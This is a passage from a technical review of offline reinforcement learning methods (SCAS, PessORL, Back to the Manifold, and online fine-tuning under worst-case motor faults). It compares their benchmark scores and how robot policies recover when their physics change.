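The missing region is much wider than the noise that SCAS trained on, so the network must have extrapolated from what it learned at the region's edge. Extrapolating is easy for a point robot in an open area, where a push to the right moves it right everywhere. A leg behaves differently with its foot on the ground than in the air, so what the network learns about one posture may not apply to another.

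Mao and colleagues added the SCAS term to CQL, TD3+BC and IQL to measure how much recovery training adds to these standard learners. They kept the physics the same. The table shows average scores over nine walking datasets and the scores on one of them.

| Learner | Nine logs, alone | Nine logs, with SCAS term | Hopper medium, alone | Hopper medium, with SCAS term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 75.4 | 83.9 | 53.0 | 96.1 |
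| TD3+BC | 75.3 | 77.0 | 59.3 | 66.6 |
| IQL | 76.9 | 81.1 | 66.2 | 76.8 |
| SCAS | 85.0 | | 102.5 | |

All three learners improved on average, but none reached the average of SCAS alone. Mao and colleagues suggest that the combinations are too conservative because both parts discourage unfamiliar actions. TD3+BC, whose cloning term ties the policy most directly to the logged commands, gained the least. This fits the idea that such a constraint limits recovery, but it is a single comparison, and TD3+BC also differs from the others in ways besides its constraint.

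The gains also depend on the robot. Over the twelve walking logs, SCAS's total score was 91 points higher than IQL's, and 85 of those points came from the four Hopper logs. Small balance errors harm the one-legged Hopper most, so learning to correct them should help it most. On the HalfCheetah medium log, adding the SCAS term slightly lowered the scores of all three learners.

### Steering by familiarity

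Two other methods steer the policy by how familiar a state is. PessORL, the method from *Dealing with the Unknown*, lowers the value of unfamiliar states so that the policy is drawn toward familiar ones. It fits an ensemble of dynamics models to the log and treats disagreement among their predictions as a sign that a state is unfamiliar. To the CQL objective it adds

$$\varepsilon\left(\log\sum_{s}\zeta(s)\,e^{V(s)} - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V(s)\right]\right)$$

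where $\zeta(s)$ is a state's share of the total disagreement and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength. Minimizing this term pushes down the values of states that are both unfamiliar and highly rated, and pushes up those of logged states. If two sampled states have the same value but the models disagree nine times as much about one of them, that state receives 90 percent of the downward push.

PessORL was tested in simulated mazes, using a log of about 1,000 expert journeys from the same start to the same goal. At test time, the robot started at a random point. PessORL outperformed behavior cloning, CQL and the other baselines in both a hard and a very hard maze, according to learning curves from three runs each. On 16 standard walking logs, it scored higher than CQL on 15, including 76 against 63 on Hopper's medium log, though many of the gaps were small. Behavior cloning beat PessORL on four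 of the eight logs that contained expert data, including HalfCheetah's expert log, where it scored 94 and PessORL scored 71. The paper attributes this to excessive pessimism, which sometimes makes the values for unfamiliar states and actions too low.

It is less clear how PessORL teaches a policy to return to the data. Its algorithm updates the policy network only in logged states, as CQL does. Low values can discourage the policy from leaving the data, but the log has no outcomes for actions taken far from the logged states. The added term doesn't distinguish actions that lead back to the data from actions that lead further away. PessORL's success in the mazes must therefore come partly from how the networks generalize.

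*Back to the Manifold* (2022) makes the way back explicit with a separate recovery policy, which it adds to behavior cloning. The researchers worked with a real two-armed robot that a person controlled through a virtual reality headset, and the task was to move a small plastic cylinder to a larger one. The method first trains an encoder $E$, a network that turns a camera image into a point $z$ in space. The training makes a movement command $a$ shift that point by exactly $a$:

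$$E(s') = E(s) + a$$

The researchers recorded six extra trajectories, totaling 1,741 steps, in which the arm moved around the workspace. The method isn't strictly offline, although the same encoder can serve several tasks.

A further network estimates the density $\rho(z)$, a measure of how often the demonstrations visited each point. The recovery policy moves the hand in the direction in which the density rises fastest:

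$$\pi_R(s) = \eta\,\nabla_z\,\rho(E(s))$$

The robot executes a weighted average of the cloned command and the recovery command, with more weight on recovery where the density is low. If the weight on cloning is 0.3, the weight on recovery is 0.7.

The tests included pushing the arm away from the demonstrated path. With the recovery policy, the robot returned and finished the task, while behavior cloning alone failed. This is one of the few tests of recovery on a physical robot, but the only baseline was cloning, so the result doesn't show how CQL, IQL or TD3+BC would have responded to the same push. The approach also suits this task unusually well, because a hand can move toward the demonstrations in a straight line, while a falling robot can't simply move its body back upright.

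### A way back learned on a healthy robot

These methods differ in where they send the robot, but they all learn how to get there from the log. SDC and SCAS use a dynamics model, C-CQL uses an inverse dynamics model, and *Back to the Manifold* uses an encoder that links commands to movements. All of these models describe the robot as it was during recording.

In the weak-knee example, a command of 0.5 moved a healthy knee ten degrees, and the weak knee needs 0.83 for the same movement. SCAS would train the policy to return the leg to a good logged posture, which is still a sensible aim. Its constraint applies to outcomes, so it wouldn't forbid a command of 0.83. But its dynamics model predicts that 0.5 is enough, so the policy learns 0.5 and the weak knee moves only six degrees. With a model of the weak knee, the same training rule would teach the right command.

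A model that is wrong about the physics can still be useful. Suppose the leaning robot learns to correct every lean above 0.1 with the command that its model predicts will reduce the lean to 0.04. For a positive lean $x$, that command is $u = 0.04 - 1.2x$. For a push to a lean of 0.3, the table compares this policy with the network that repeats its edge command of 0.08.

| Physics at test time | Repeats edge command | Trained to return |
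|---|---|---|
| As in the log | Back in the logged range after 7 steps | After 1 step |
| Lean grows by 50 percent per step instead of 20 | Falls | After 2 steps |
| Commands move the robot twice as far | After 2 steps | After 7 steps, swinging from side to side |

In the second row, the trained command is too weak for the new physics but still strong enough to bring the robot back. In the third, which might correspond to a much lighter robot, the command overshoots, so the lean goes from 0.3 to −0.28, then 0.256, and gradually settles. If a push tilted this robot past 0.4, each swing would be larger than the last and it would fall, whereas the simple edge command would bring it back from any lean below 0.8. Training to return under nominal physics can therefore help under one change in physics and hurt under another.

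*Back to the Manifold* probably tolerates weak motors better than the others, because it computes a new direction from every camera image. If the arm moved only 60 percent as far as commanded, it would still move toward the demonstrations but arrive later. A fault that changed the direction it moved would be more serious.

Mao and colleagues examined errors in the dynamics model, but only under nominal physics, by training SCAS with copies of the model saved at different stages of its training. Policies did better as the model became more accurate, until the scores leveled off, so the return training depends on the model's quality. However, an unfinished model makes many kinds of mistakes, whereas a fully trained model of a healthy robot would make the same mistake about a weak knee at every step.

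### Practice with faulty motors

The missing information can come from practice. Ayabe and colleagues trained policies offline with TD3+BC for 5 million updates on D4RL expert logs, then trained them further in the simulator for a million steps with the online algorithm TD3. Before the online training, they searched for the motor faults that harmed the offline policy most, using the method and fault ranges from the earlier tests by Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues. During the online training, they applied these faults with a probability of 0.5 in Hopper and 0.1 in the other two robots.

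For comparison, Ayabe and colleagues ran the same practice with healthy motors and with random faults. They also trained policies online from scratch with worst-case faults. The table shows normalized scores, averaged over five training runs with 100 test episodes each. Faults were always present in the random and adversarial tests.

| Robot | Test | Offline only | Practice, healthy motors | Practice, random faults | Practice, worst-case faults | From scratch, worst-case faults |
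|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Normal | 111.1 | 88.5 | 102.5 | 84.3 | 80.9 |
| | Random | 62.9 | 78.5 | 95.8 | 89.3 | 77.2 |
| | Adversarial | 13.7 | 16.7 | 57.4 | 83.5 | 57.0 |
| HalfCheetah | Normal | 96.6 | 92.7 | 93.7 | 89.7 | 34.2 |
| | Random | 75.0 | 73.4 | 82.7 | 73.8 | 30.5 |
| | Adversarial | 12.1 | 41.0 | 51.7 | 55.3 | 27.6 |
| Ant | Normal | 119.9 | 127.7 | 134.2 | 130.0 | 34.4 |
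| | Random | 86.6 | 103.4 | 104.6 | 99.6 | 31.8 |
| | Adversarial | −21.0 | 32.9 | 56.2 | 91.6 | 24.0 |

Practice with worst-case faults raised the score under such faults by 70 points on Hopper, 43 on HalfCheetah and 113 on Ant. None of the offline recovery methods has shown similar gains against lasting faults. Practice with random faults worked best under random faults on all three robots, so an operator who expects ordinary wear wouldn't need the adversarial search.

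The column for healthy motors is the most relevant to the argument about recovery. These policies met no faults during online practice, yet their scores under worst-case faults rose by 29 points on HalfCheetah and 54 on Ant, though only 3 on Hopper. Practice on the ordinary robot therefore made them more robust, as we would expect if online agents learn from their own stumbles. But the practice phase also dropped the cloning term, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from new data and how much from the looser training rule.

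Nominal return fell by 27 points on Hopper and 7 on HalfCheetah, and rose by 10 on Ant. Hopper lost 23 points even when it practiced with healthy motors, so most of its loss doesn't come from the faults. Continued online training seems to have degraded a policy that was already hopping well.

The gains would probably be smaller against the faults that most damage the fine-tuned policies. Ayabe and colleagues tested on a new set of faults, but their search again targeted the offline policy. A fine-tuned policy may have different weak points, so a search aimed at it might find more damaging faults. The paper's standard errors also treat 500 test episodes from only five training runs as independent, which understates the uncertainty.

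Ayabe and colleagues also tested the policies against an attack that uses the slope of the value function to pick a new disturbance at every step. The offline Ant policy scored 72.1 under this attack. After practice with fixed worst-case faults, it scored between 45 and 54, so practicing with one kind of fault made it worse at handling another. Practicing against the step-by-step attack raised the Ant score to 97.1, but a HalfCheetah policy trained that way scored 70.1 with healthy motors, down from 96.6.

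### Adjusting the difficulty

Ayabe and colleagues also tried to reduce the nominal cost by changing how often faults occur. One schedule raises the fault probability $q$ steadily. The other adjusts it according to the policy's results:

$$\Delta q = \eta\left(\bar{R}_n - \bar{R}_{n-1}\right)$$

Here $\bar{R}_n$ is the smoothed test score after the $n$-th evaluation, and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. The changes add up, so while $q$ stays between 0 and 1, it equals its starting value plus $\eta$ times the policy's total improvement so far. If the score falls, faults become rarer again.

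After 3 million steps, the adaptive and steady schedules scored about the same under worst-case faults, but the adaptive one scored higher with healthy motors: 97.5 against 76.5 on Hopper, 93.0 against 88.7 on HalfCheetah and 130.8 against 123.7 on Ant. Ayabe and colleagues explain that under the steady schedule, data from the faulty robot gradually crowd out data from the healthy one. The adaptive schedule isn't stable on Hopper, though. Its score with healthy motors was 100.2 after 1 million steps, 75.0 after 2 million and 97.5 after 3 million, so the loss in healthy-motor performance depends heavily on when training stops.

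The approach also works with a different offline learner. Ayabe and colleagues trained policies with IQL, then continued training them with SAC and the adaptive schedule for 3 million steps. Scores under worst-case faults rose from 15.8 to 66.9 on Hopper, from 4.9 to 65.9 on HalfCheetah and from −24.0 to 113.9 on Ant. The nominal score improved on HalfCheetah and Ant but fell by nearly a third on Hopper, from 107.6 to 73.6, which they call a slight decrease.

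Even the shorter practice phase takes a million steps, as many as the whole D4RL expert log contains. That is easy to run in a simulator, but the simulator would have to represent the real faults well enough for the learned compensation to carry over to a physical robot. Practicing on the robot itself would mean running it for a long time with faults chosen to make it fail.

### The cloning term once new data arrive

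Ayabe and colleagues repeated the practice with worst-case faults, keeping TD3+BC's cloning term and all other settings unchanged. On all three robots, the policies improved more slowly and finished lower than those without the term. Pessimism thus held back adaptation once the log was no longer the only source of data, but the final difference was small.

The size of the effect makes sense if the cloning term compares the policy with the commands in the replay buffer, the store of experience used for training. In the weak-knee example, the policy has to move from a command of 0.5 to 0.83. With the settings of the earlier TD3+BC example, the term lets the policy move 0.125 away from the stored command, so the policy would stop at 0.625 if the stored command were always 0.5. But the buffer fills with the policy's own recent commands, so the term slows the change without preventing it. Once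 commands near 0.625 have replaced the old ones, the policy can move on to 0.75, and after another round it can reach 0.83.

In Hopper, the buffer contained no logged data when practice began, so the cloning term never compared the policy with the expert log. For the other two robots, the buffer started with a tenth of the log. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a learner that keeps its policy close to the original log throughout.

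Logged data can slow adaptation even without a cloning term. Ayabe and colleagues varied how much of the expert log they put into the buffer before practice with worst-case faults. HalfCheetah and Ant learned faster and performed better by the end with some logged data, though using more than a tenth of the log made little further difference. Hopper did better with less logged data, which the researchers attribute to a mismatch between the clean data and the faulty robot.
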